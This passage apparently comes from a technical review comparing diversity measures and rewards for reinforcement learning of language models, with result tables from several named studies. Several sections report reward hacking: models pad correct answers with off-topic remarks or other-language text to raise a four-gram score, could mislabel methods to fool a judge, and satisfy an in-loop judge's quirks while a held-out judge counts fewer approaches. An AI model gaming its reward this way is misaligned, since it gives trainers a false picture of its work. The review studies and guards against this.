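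Researchers also use judges for evaluation. Version 1.1 of NoveltyBench includes official instructions for grouping by a language model, which Gao and colleagues used with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to evaluate their models. Other judges assess whole sets instead of partitioning them. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), GPT-5.4 rates a set of 32 solutions from 0 to 10 for variety of logic, formulas and overall approach. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), the judge decides which of two sets contains more distinct approaches, under instructions that exclude bugs, guesses and different answers reached by the same method. Such assessments can compare two trained models, but unlike a partition, they don't identify which rollout in a group deserves extra credit.

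### Overlapping strategies, long inputs and reward hacking

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may misplace solutions whose strategies are ambiguous or overlap. For example, a solution that starts with the quadratic formula, gets stuck and finishes by factoring has to go into one cluster, although it uses both methods. A judge that groups by a poor criterion, such as whether a solution checks its answer at the end, can misplace every rollout in the group, whereas a classifier's error affects one pair.

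Putting the whole group into one call also makes the input long. Orney and colleagues allow responses of up to 4,096 tokens, so a group of eight can reach nearly 33,000. They warn that much longer responses would be harder for the judge to compare. Hu and colleagues allow up to 20,480 tokens per response for two of their models, so a full group can reach about 164,000. To cluster these well, the judge has to find the decisive step in each solution, which may come after many abandoned attempts, and retain it while processing the others.

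Orney and colleagues acknowledge reward hacking as a further limit. Their judge puts guesses and gibberish in cluster 100, but a model could also learn to describe a familiar method in unfamiliar terms. For example, it could call its solution a "symmetry argument" and then apply the quadratic formula. The judge should ignore the label, but if it sometimes doesn't, training will reinforce the labels that mislead it. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

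*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) uses simple rules instead of a judge to catch falsely declared strategies. It trains a model to write programs for industrial optimisation problems, and the model declares its strategy, such as heuristic search, in each response. Correct responses with rare strategies earn a bonus, so the model could gain by attaching a rare label to a program that really calls an exact solver. To prevent this, the rules check the declared strategy against the content of the response before it receives a bonus. This works when trainers can list the strategies in advance and recognise each one in the code. For open-ended mathematics, they would need to know every useful method beforehand, including those they hope the model will discover.

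## Which differences should count, and how well each measure finds them

An n-gram count rewards new wording whether or not the trainer wants to reward it. A classifier or judge applies a written criterion, and these criteria differ between measures, so two measures can both work perfectly and still divide the same group of samples differently.

### The written criteria applied to the eight attempts

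The criteria for mathematics differ mainly in how they treat steps within a method. Hu and colleagues tell their judge to ignore sub-steps. Under DARLING's instructions (Li and colleagues) and the Poly-EPO rubric (Orney and colleagues), solutions that differ at a key step also count as distinct. Lee and colleagues look for differences in tools, set-up or viewpoint, and compare only correct solutions. NoveltyBench instead counts two responses as distinct if a reader who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other.

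The table applies these criteria to the six correct attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Attempts 1 to 5 use the quadratic formula (attempt 4 works out the discriminant first), and attempt 8 factors. An attempt's score is the share of the other five correct attempts in a different cluster.

| Criterion | Clusters | Attempt 1 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, for a reader who only wants the roots | All six together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
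| Hu and colleagues | 1 to 5; 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 to 5; 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| DARLING or Poly-EPO, if the discriminant is a key step | 1, 2, 3 and 5; 4; 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The finest partition rewards working out the discriminant first as much as using a new method, while the coarsest gives no reward to any correct attempt. Which attempts count as distinct under NoveltyBench's criterion also depends on the reader. A student who has seen attempt 5, which is almost all symbols, would benefit from seeing a solution by factoring, but might benefit just as much from attempt 1, which writes out every step of the method used in attempt 5.

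The two failed attempts cause further disagreement. Someone who has seen the sign error in attempt 6 would benefit from a correct solution, but someone who has seen a correct solution gains nothing from attempt 6. Under NoveltyBench's criterion, whether the two responses count as distinct therefore depends on which is read first, but a partition must either group them or separate them regardless of order.

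Orney and colleagues want new strategies to count even when they fail. For example, they argue that a model that tries dynamic programming on an algorithmic problem and fails the tests should keep refining that strategy instead of going straight back to exhaustive search. A failed attempt at factoring would therefore add to the diversity of its set under Poly-EPO, whereas Lee and colleagues would leave it out.

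A model may reach a new method gradually, and a fine criterion can reward intermediate steps that a coarse one would miss. But a fine criterion can also reward small variations, which are easy to produce. When Lee and colleagues first asked a judge to cluster solutions by approach, it often separated solutions over differences in notation, formatting or a final check. Their finished instructions tell the judge to ignore such differences and to merge solutions when in doubt. Taken literally, these instructions are too coarse. Their examples of different tools are broad categories such as calculus, geometry and number theory, so a judge could put factoring and the quadratic formula in the same cluster because both are algebra.

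### What a second approach is worth

Lee and colleagues also tested whether using different approaches is useful. They asked models to solve each problem by following given plans, then compared sets of 16 solutions that all followed one plan with sets of 16 split evenly among four plans. Both kinds of set had the same expected accuracy per solution. The table shows how often a majority vote was right and how often at least one solution was right.

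| Model | Majority vote, one approach | Majority vote, four approaches | Any correct, one approach | Any correct, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Solutions that share an approach tend to fail together, so spreading attempts across different approaches protects against a bad choice of plan. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans instead of using ones written by GPT-5.2. With its own plans, its majority-vote accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.8%.

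These gains also come only from problems with at least three workable approaches. Such problems made up 48.6% of OlympiadBench and 32.9% of the MATH training set, but only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. School-level word problems therefore offer almost no new approaches to reward, and a measure that shows a lot of variety there is probably detecting differences in presentation.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on three approaches to each problem, and another on one approach written in three formats. On OlympiadBench, at least one of three solutions was correct for 69.8% of problems with the first model and 65.8% with the second. On 60 AIME problems, the first model did worse by one problem. These results modestly support counting differences in approach, but one of the three formats was a compact version with little prose, which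 may itself have lowered the second model's accuracy.

### Comparing outputs and counting answers

For some tasks, software can decide whether two responses differ without judging their meaning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) treats two programs as equivalent when they give the same output on all test inputs, so renaming variables or adding comments doesn't make a program count as different. This test is also always consistent across pairs, whereas a pairwise classifier can label A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C.

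Comparing programs by executing them ignores how they compute their outputs. Two sorting programs that use different algorithms count as equivalent, while a copy of one with a small bug counts as distinct. When a task fixes the correct output for every input, all correct programs fall into one cluster, so a reward with a quality gate has no variety left to encourage. Execution is more useful when the task leaves the behaviour open. For example, there are many good ways to write a function that scores how similar two words are, and they give different scores. The result still depends on the test inputs, since two programs may agree on all of them and differ on others.

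In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) base the reward on how often each completion appears in the whole group. Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), encourages the model to choose uniformly among the valid completions, and they demonstrate it with prompts that have many of them. Suppose the prompt asks for a day of the week, and the answer is Monday in six of eight rollouts and Thursday in the other two. Monday is far above its fair share of about one in seven, so a reward of this kind favours the other days.

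A frequency count needs no encoder or judge when a program can recognise each valid answer. It suits requests for a random day or number, where an even spread is clearly right. It suits recommendations less well, because a user who asks for a restaurant may want the best ones to come up more often than acceptable ones. Anschel and colleagues report that their approach extends to open-ended prompts and doesn't reduce accuracy on standard benchmarks.

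Neither rule would help with the quadratic equation, where all the correct attempts give the same roots.

### Stories with the dimensions fixed in advance

Another option is to list the features that should vary. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* does this for fiction, with nine genres, three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy), three tones (humorous, somber and neutral), and the names in a story. A language-model judge assigns each story one genre, one style and one tone.

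For each of these three features, the reward favours an even spread:

score = 1 − (distance of the label's count from the nearest ideal count) / (largest possible distance)

In a group of ten stories with three possible tones, the ideal count for each tone is 3 or 4, and a count can be at most 6 away from the nearest ideal. If eight stories are somber and two are humorous, each somber story scores 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 and each humorous one scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. A further penalty applies to uneven splits such as 4, 4 and 2, where two tones have 4 stories but only one should.

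Names have no fixed list, so their score depends on repetition:

name score = (1 − average share of the other stories that contain each name)⁵

A story with two names, one of which appears in four of the other nine stories and the other in none, has an average share of 0.22 and a score of 0.28. With an early version of this reward, the model learned to add names. Its groups of ten stories contained 62 different names on average, compared with 28 for the original model. A cap based on the original model's usual number of names reduced the average to 26.

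The diversity reward is the average of the four scores. A story receives it only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no remarks outside the story. The method, called DivLM, further pretrains the model on fiction before this reinforcement learning stage. The table shows how many genres, tones and styles appeared on average in ten stories from Llama-3.1-8B.

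| Version | Genres (of 9) | Tones (of 3) | Styles (of 3) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| After pretraining on fiction | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.174 |
| Then trained on embedding distance | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.230 |
| Then trained on the four features | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.226 |

Rewarding embedding distance increased the range of genres but undid the pretraining's gains in tone and style. Rewarding the four features increased all of them and reached almost the same embedding distance. An encoder seems more sensitive to changes of genre than of tone, which would make sense if it mainly represents subject matter. Pretraining contributed a lot to the result, though. Without it, the same reward raised the genre count only to 2.3 and left the tone count unchanged.

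These counts rely on the same categories that the reward used, so human ratings are a useful check. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 3.87 for diversity, against 2.82 for DQO, the determinant method of Chen and colleagues, and 2.95 for a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected stories. The preference method had the highest embedding distance of the three, so distance and human judgement ranked the methods differently. But fewer than 2% of its stories were complete in the main test, and the raters may have marked its diversity down because the writing was poor. They didn't rate the version trained on embedding distance, which would have been the most direct comparison.

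The paper reports that its judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, but this figure includes the quality checks, on which agreement is easier. For genre, tone and style alone, the judge matched the combined human label 85.4% of the time, about as often as pairs of people matched each other (84.8%). This comparison covers only the 100 stories that people labelled.

A fixed list of features makes the target clear, but the reward ignores any difference outside the list. Plot is not one of the four features, so two somber, descriptive fantasy stories count as the same in genre, tone and style even if their plots are entirely different. A story that reuses another's plot with new names also gets full credit for the change in names.

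### Agreement with people on short answers

After choosing a criterion, a trainer needs to know how often a measure applies it as a person would. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained was right on 78% of NoveltyBench's 100 held-out pairs of chat responses, and the original classifier was right on 79%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two general-purpose models from OpenAI, scored lower.

The two classifiers' scores differ by a single pair, which is too little to mean much. Their lead over the general models also needs to be large to be meaningful. If a classifier and a general model disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, the classifier has to be right on at least 15 of those, a lead of 10 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

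The comparison also favours the classifiers because they were trained on NoveltyBench's other labels. They could learn how the labeller tended to decide close cases, while a general model had to work from instructions. This advantage is fair if the aim is to reproduce those labels, but it doesn't show that the classifiers judge novelty better.

GPT-4o and o1-mini both date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the judges a trainer would use now. It also covers only short answers to open-ended prompts, so a trainer can't assume either kind of measure would do as well on long mathematical solutions.

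Li and colleagues' results also show that counting different word sequences can miss a loss of distinct responses. When ordinary GRPO cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's distinct responses on NoveltyBench by more than half, the share of different four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct responses also fell, but the share of different sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. Long word sequences seldom recur even in paraphrases, so a measure based on them starts near its maximum and has little room to fall when responses become less distinct.

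### Measuring surprise

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a measure that uses neither labels nor embeddings. A base model, which has only been pretrained, is given the responses to a prompt one after another. If the responses repeat each other, the earlier ones help the model predict the later ones, whereas varied responses remain hard to predict.

The measure expresses surprise in bits per byte of text and averages over many random orderings of the responses. The final score is

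diversity = coherence × surprise at the last response, given all the others

where coherence is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise when the model reads each response alone. Suppose that responses average 1.2 bits per byte alone, which gives a coherence of 0.44. If the surprise at the last response drops to 0.3 after the model has read the others, the score is 0.13. If it drops only to 1.0, the score is 0.44. Random letters stay surprising however many examples the model has read, but their coherence is close to zero. At 6 bits per byte, they score only 0.09.

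Khoriaty and colleagues tested the measure on McDiv, a benchmark that Tevet and Berant built from human writing. A worker writes five different continuations of a text, then chooses one and paraphrases it five times. A good measure should give the first set a higher score than the second. The table shows each measure's best accuracy with a single cut-off, on the task where the surprise measure did best. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

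| Measure | McDiv | McDiv nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 89.7% | 85.0% |

Distinct-n has almost no correlation with the labels in any of the three nuggets tasks, which suggests that this selection balances word overlap between the two kinds of set. If so, distinct-n fails there because of how the sets were selected, but the other measures still have to find differences that word overlap doesn't reveal. Sentence embeddings found these differences better than the surprise measure did on every task, and a larger base model didn't close the gap. Khoriaty and colleagues also chose the surprise measure's formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so even its second place may overstate how well it works.

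The measure worked better as a check on whole models. For OLMo-2-7B, its average on general instructions fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Khoriaty and colleagues had chosen the formula before this test. Word counts and embeddings also detected the loss of diversity.

The base model is appealing for a training reward because it compares a response with the whole group and can detect any pattern it can learn, such as a joke structure that all the responses share. But there is no way to specify which patterns matter. A solution in long prose may score as surprising after seven written mostly in symbols, even if it uses the same method. The choice of base model also changes the result. With GPT-2, a coherent set with several kinds of response scored higher than a scrambled one (0.26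 against 0.19), as Khoriaty and colleagues intended, but with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B it scored lower (0.19 against 0.29).

### Wording and approach in mathematics

Sentence embeddings perform strongly on McDiv, but that result doesn't hold for mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared the usual measures with human labels of the approach used, a check missing from earlier defences of embedding distance.

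The labelled set has four pairs of correct solutions for each of 20 problems, chosen so that two pairs share an approach and two do not. Bigram distance (one minus the share of adjacent word pairs that two solutions have in common) and embedding distance both sometimes rated solutions with the same approach as different and solutions with different approaches as similar. In one example, two solutions use the discriminant but arrange the algebra differently, while a third uses another idea in similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions farther apart than the pair with different ideas.

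Lee and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. One is *scaffolding*, the material that most correct solutions share whatever their approach, such as the restated problem, routine set-up and answer format. They estimated it for each problem by finding the share of correct solutions that contain each word in a solution, then averaging those shares. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both measures were much worse at separating approaches, because little of the text reflected the approach.

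The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes alone put solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole layout as well added little distance. A surface measure can therefore give the wrong result even when a model hasn't transformed its style.

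They then ran a larger test with five measures: bigram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of unique equations, and a method that splits each solution into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. GPT-5.2 sorted correct solutions by approach, and the test was whether each measure could identify which of two sets of four solutions covered more approaches. All five measures did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse when the comparison was two against three or three against four.

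Part of this decline is arithmetic. Counting the differing pairs in each set shows that the later comparisons would be closer even with a perfect same-or-different measure.

| Comparison | Differing pairs in the less varied set | Differing pairs in the more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

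After the first comparison, the sets differ by only one pair, so ordinary errors matter more. When Lee and colleagues scored single pairs instead of sets, the measures did about as well as in the easiest set comparison. This fits that explanation, although Lee and colleagues see it as a sign that the distances themselves are at fault. Both can be true, since the measures also got many single pairs wrong.

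On single pairs, embedding distance was surprisingly the weakest measure for all three models that supplied solutions, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. The step-by-step method, which needs a language model to extract the steps, did no better than bigram distance. Four other encoders, two of them built for computer code, also failed on the harder set comparisons. Among n-gram lengths from 2 to 4, bigrams matched the approaches best, so DARLING's experiments with four-word sequences may not show how well surface measures can perform.

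The reference labels are imperfect too. Two people agreed on 91% of pairs in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. A quadratic equation has a short list of named methods, while two geometric arguments may use the same construction differently. The harder set comparisons also depend on finer distinctions made by GPT-5.2, which agreed poorly with the human labels on pairs where people disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 5 matched 85% of the human labels, the same share as GPT-5.2. But the two judges made different mistakes, since Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 89% of the clear pairs and GPT-5.2 on 97%.

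Lee and colleagues found that training on surface measures maintained scores on those measures while the number of approaches fell. They didn't test DARLING's mathematics classifier or Poly-EPO's small judge, so their results don't show whether either does better than counting word pairs.

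## What happens to each measure once a model is trained on it

A measure can describe a fixed set of responses fairly well and still fail as a reward. Training makes high-scoring responses more common regardless of why they scored well, so a flaw that affects a few responses in a test set can spread to most of the model's output. *Reward hacking* is when a model raises its reward without doing what the trainer wanted. Researchers need a *held-out* measure, which plays no part in training, to detect it, because the *in-loop* measure that supplies the reward can look good whether or not the model is reward hacking.

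### Padding against a four-gram count

Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed only in the measure of distinctness. One used DARLING's classifier, and the other used the share of four-grams unique to each response. The adjusted win rate in the table corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct responses (NoveltyBench) | Different four-grams |
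|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality × unique four-grams | 53.8% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 55.2% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

The DARLING model and the model trained on the four-gram reward scored about the same on judged quality, but the four-gram model produced far fewer distinct responses. DARLING's output even contained slightly more distinct four-grams, the kind of diversity the four-gram model was trained to increase. Four-grams seldom recur in chat, so the four-gram score may have been nearly the same for every response in a group and given the model little guidance.

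In mathematics the four-gram reward did worse.

| Benchmark | Problems | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, four-grams | pass@128, GRPO | pass@128, four-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.27 | 40.03 | 70.37 | 67.47 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.51 | 17.44 | 53.33 | 57.47 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30 | 24.66 | 25.55 | 63.24 | 60.55 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 7.14 | 6.95 | 26.72 | 32.35 |
| Average | | 23.40 | 22.49 | 53.42 | 54.46 |

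Li and colleagues write that the four-gram reward underperforms plain GRPO. Their averages, which count every benchmark equally, show this for pass@1 but not for pass@128. When every problem counts equally instead, the four-gram run also has a lower pass@128 than GRPO, at 65.4% compared with 67.7%.

The outputs suggest what went wrong. The model often wrote in another language or reflected on how hard the problem was. In one example, it gave its final answer, 8, then added sections on what it found hard, what it learned and which similar problems it expected to meet.

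Padding raises the score because the score is the fraction of a response's four-grams that appear nowhere else in its group. Suppose a correct solution contains 100 four-grams, 10 of which are unique in this sense, so it scores 0.10. If the model appends 100 four-grams that no other response contains, the score becomes 110/200, or 0.55. The solution is still correct, so its reward also rises by 0.45. If the other seven responses are also correct and still score 0.10, the padded response gets an advantage of +0.39 and each of the others gets −0.06. Another 200 new four-grams would bring the score to 0.78.

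The padding has to be new each time. If another response in the group ended with the same 100 four-grams, they would no longer be unique, and the score would drop to 10/200, or 0.05. Loose personal remarks work because they vary from sample to sample. A passage in another language also works, since it shares almost no four-grams with English responses. Restricting the reward to correct answers doesn't help when the padding follows a correct answer. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör added their length penalty to prevent similar padding in translation.

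### Added detail and the classifier

Padding shouldn't change the output of a classifier that identifies the underlying method. But the count of 5.49 is weak evidence that DARLING's chat classifier stays accurate once a model is trained on it, because the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human labels. The four-gram model's reward didn't use those labels, so the choice of test may explain part of its lower count.

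The mathematics results don't have this problem. DARLING averaged 61.0% at pass@128, compared with 54.5% for the four-gram reward. But those results are for DARLING's other classifier, and pass@k doesn't measure how many methods a model used.

Sample answers suggest how a model might satisfy the chat classifier without giving new answers. When asked for a random animal, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama chose the quokka four times and added nothing about it. After DARLING, it chose an axolotl, a narwhal and two quokkas, each with facts or comments about the animal. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, the original model chose 53 every time, and the trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the trained model's answers included the claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model without tools doesn't have.

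The choices did become more varied, but the explanations also make repeated choices look different, as with the two Bellroy wallet recommendations.

These are a few chosen examples, and they compare DARLING only with the original model. Rewarding quality alone may have lengthened the answers, since reward models often prefer detail. The length correction to the win rate gives a rough check, because it should grow as answers get longer. It lowers the win rate by 0.7 points for the original model, 8.3 for GRPO, 10.2 for DARLING and 12.6 for the four-gram reward. If the correction tracks length, most of the growth in length happens under ordinary GRPO, and the diversity rewards add a little more.

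### An embedding and a classifier on the same data

Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an embedding reward and with DARLING's classifier reward, using the same 21,075 open-ended prompts and groups of eight. They sampled 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. They measured embedding distance with an encoder not used in training, counted distinct responses with NoveltyBench's classifier, and scored quality out of 100 with a large Qwen model. They also trained versions with an extra reward for distance from the original model's responses. The last column counts only distinct responses that are both good and far from the original model's.

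| Reward | Embedding diversity (× 100) | Distinct responses | Quality | Distinct, good and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
| Embedding distance | 26.0 | 37.1 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| Classifier | 11.7 | 20.5 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| Embedding distance, with the extra reward | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Classifier, with the extra reward | 18.0 | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |

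Without the extra reward, training on embedding distance doubled the number of distinct responses, while training on the classifier hardly changed it. This is surprising because the benchmark uses the same labels as the classifier reward, which should give that reward an advantage.

The likely cause is the way each reward handles quality. Albalak and colleagues describe the two methods as differing only in how they measure diversity, but their settings differ in other ways. The embedding method passes the reward model's score q through a smooth *quality gate*:

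quality = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + 5))

A response with a score of −5 keeps half of its diversity credit, one with −3 keeps 88%, and one with 0 keeps 99%. Above about −3, better quality adds almost no credit, so the credit depends almost entirely on distance. This is consistent with the embedding model's loss of quality.

The classifier method multiplies diversity by the raw score, so quality always counts. But a raw score can be negative, which reverses the effect of the diversity reward. With a score of −4, a response with a diversity of 0.2 gets −0.8, while one with a diversity of 1 gets −4. Centring the gate at −5 suggests that negative scores were common. The classifier model also trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) and the embedding model for two. The comparison therefore can't establish which measure is better.

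The two models also developed different styles. When a prompt asked for a time traveller's first impression of a new era, the embedding model replied in one line, while the classifier model wrote a long numbered list with bold headings and invented statistics. Albalak and colleagues report the same difference in length and formatting across all prompts. This supports the impression that DARLING's answers grow longer, although the raw quality score may again be partly responsible.

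With the embedding reward, sampling more responses moved the model further from its old answers without making its responses more varied. When Albalak and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 64, distance from the original model's responses rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but the number of distinct responses fell from 33.4 to 24.5 and quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1, with some fluctuation in between. They measured distance with a different encoder from the one used in training, so the increase was not just a result of the model exploiting a quirk of the training encoder.

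Their own method, *creative priming*, leaves the responding model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt. The reward still relies on embedding distance, but training can't push the responding model towards one-line answers or long lists. A judge also scores the hints, for example on whether they are specific and faithful to the prompt. With the extra reward, the method produced 45.3 distinct responses at a quality of 85.7, and 22.8 that were also good and new. The second model could still write hints that call for a strange style, so freezing the responding model reduces the opportunities for reward hacking but doesn't remove them.

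### Quality gates and penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains on embedding distance with more safeguards. Its method, MoDA, adds a numbered role to the prompt, such as "You are role 3", with no description of what the role means. Six roles each answer the same prompt, and every response competes to be far from its nearest neighbour in the group:

reward = quality reward + gate × (nearest-neighbour distance) + penalties

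with weights on the first two parts. The gate is 1 if the response is good enough and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for each prompt, the program scores five responses from the original model and computes

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

Suppose the five scores have a minimum of 2, a mean of 5 and a maximum of 7, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 3. A response that scores 3.1 gets full diversity credit even though it is well below the original model's average. The gate excludes only responses that score close to or below the lowest of the five. The separate quality reward, which levels off at high scores, encourages the model to score higher.

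The penalties cover excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults, including mention of the role number. In some cases, removing the language penalty lowered quality because the model mixed languages to gain reward. This is one of the tricks that Li and colleagues saw with the four-gram count. Mixing languages can also raise the reward from an encoder-based measure, if the encoder places a text in another language far from an English text with the same meaning.

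Tests of simpler rewards show why *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a gate. A model rewarded only for diversity had the highest diversity scores but the lowest accuracy in ordinary use, and its accuracy collapsed when it answered under the numbered roles. When diversity was added to quality without a gate, the result depended heavily on the weight on diversity. A weight of 1 produced only modest diversity, while weights of 10 and 100 produced more but lowered accuracy under the roles.

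The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B without a reasoning stage. Both diversity scores are averages over four sets of open-ended prompts, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests. The second diversity score comes from a small network trained to predict whether two responses entail each other.

| Training | Embedding distance | Entailment-based diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
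| None (original model) | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, real chat prompts | 0.229 | 0.439 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, same prompts as MoDA | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MoDA clearly leads on embedding distance, the kind of measure it was trained on, but barely beats the second DARLING model on entailment-based diversity. That second comparison slightly favors DARLING, because much of its average diversity score comes from one task, proposing future scientific papers, where its quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The entailment-based measure also isn't fully independent of embedding distance, since its network uses sentence embeddings too.

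Counting the different answers avoids that problem. When a prompt asked for a shade of blue, 100 answers from MoDA contained 40 different shades, while 100 from the original model contained 18. So at least some of the extra distance comes from different answers.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that the gate protected quality. Most of it comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (48.4% to 73.4%) and TruthfulQA (22.2% to 57.9%). Accuracy rose by only 2.2 points on GSM8K and fell by 1 point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The original model scored 64.9% on TruthfulQA when it could reason first, so training may have improved how the model answers such questions more than what it knows.

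With reasoning enabled, MoDA's embedding distance on held-out chat prompts reached 0.909, close to the value for unrelated texts. On NoveltyBench, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A gate that admits mediocre responses evidently allows training to increase distance while lowering quality.

### More surface variety within the same approaches

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues used a held-out judge to check whether diversity rewards preserve different approaches. Their outcome measure is the average number of approaches that GPT-5.2 finds in 16 correct solutions to a problem. Because the number of correct solutions is fixed, a model can't score higher just by solving the problem more often. If M correct solutions fall into clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the measure is

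approaches in 16 = sum over clusters of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Each term is the probability that a random selection of 16 solutions includes at least one from that cluster. The calculation resembles the one for pass@k, with clusters in place of correct answers.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the MATH training set for 100 steps with each of three diversity rewards, and every run was repeated with three random seeds. Pass@1 and pass@32 were measured on OlympiadBench.

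| Reward | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 28.4% | 65.1% | 1.71 |
| DQO, determinant of embeddings | 25.8% | 63.0% | 1.69 |
| DIVER, word overlap | 28.8% | 66.5% | 1.61 |
| DIVER, unique equations | 29.3% | 65.2% | 1.75 |

The number of approaches varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so none of the diversity rewards clearly differs from plain GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run each, all three diversity rewards produced fewer approaches than GRPO (1.51 to 1.57, against 1.76).

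DIVER's own scores did not fall as the model's solutions narrowed to fewer approaches. Textual diversity rose between steps 25 and 100, and Lee and colleagues attribute 80.6% of that rise to greater differences between solutions with the same approach. The equation score showed a similar pattern. Sets of four solutions with the same approach gained many new equations, while sets drawn from two approaches changed little. In the example of eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0, this would be like the model learning to write out the quadratic formula in more ways.

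A trainer looking for strange outputs could miss this more easily than foreign-language text or remarks after the answer, because each solution can be correct, relevant and readable.

### A judge in the training loop

An LLM judge seems to offer a way out, since it can compare approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving their clustering instructions to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and using its verdicts as a reward for the same 3-billion-parameter model. The judge clusters only the correct solutions, and each solution's bonus depends on the size n of its cluster. They tried three formulas:

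- Square root: 1/√n
- Smoothed square root: √(3/(n + 2))
- Linear: 1/n

In the example, five of the six correct attempts use the quadratic formula and form one cluster, while the sixth uses factoring and forms its own. The factoring attempt gets a bonus of 1 under every version. Each quadratic-formula attempt gets 0.45 with the square root, 0.65 with the smoothed version and 0.20 with the linear version. The linear bonuses always add up to the number of clusters. The square-root bonuses add up to more when the clusters are even (3.46 for a split of three and three, against 3.24 for five and one), so that version also encourages clusters of equal size.

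They added these bonuses to DIVER's reward in place of its surface scores. Qwen is the in-loop judge, and GPT-5.2 is the held-out judge. The GRPO figures here come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the averages over seeds.

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches, GPT-5.2 | Approaches, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
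| Judge, square root | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge, smoothed square root | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Judge, linear | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.49 | 1.71 |

By GPT-5.2's count, all three judge-trained models use fewer approaches than the GRPO model, while by Qwen's count they use about as many. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy Qwen's particular preferences without broadening its approaches. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.2 counts more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer after training on Qwen's verdicts. With the square-root bonus, this reversal occurred within the first few steps. By the end, Qwen's count had fallen by 18% and GPT-5.2's by 38%.

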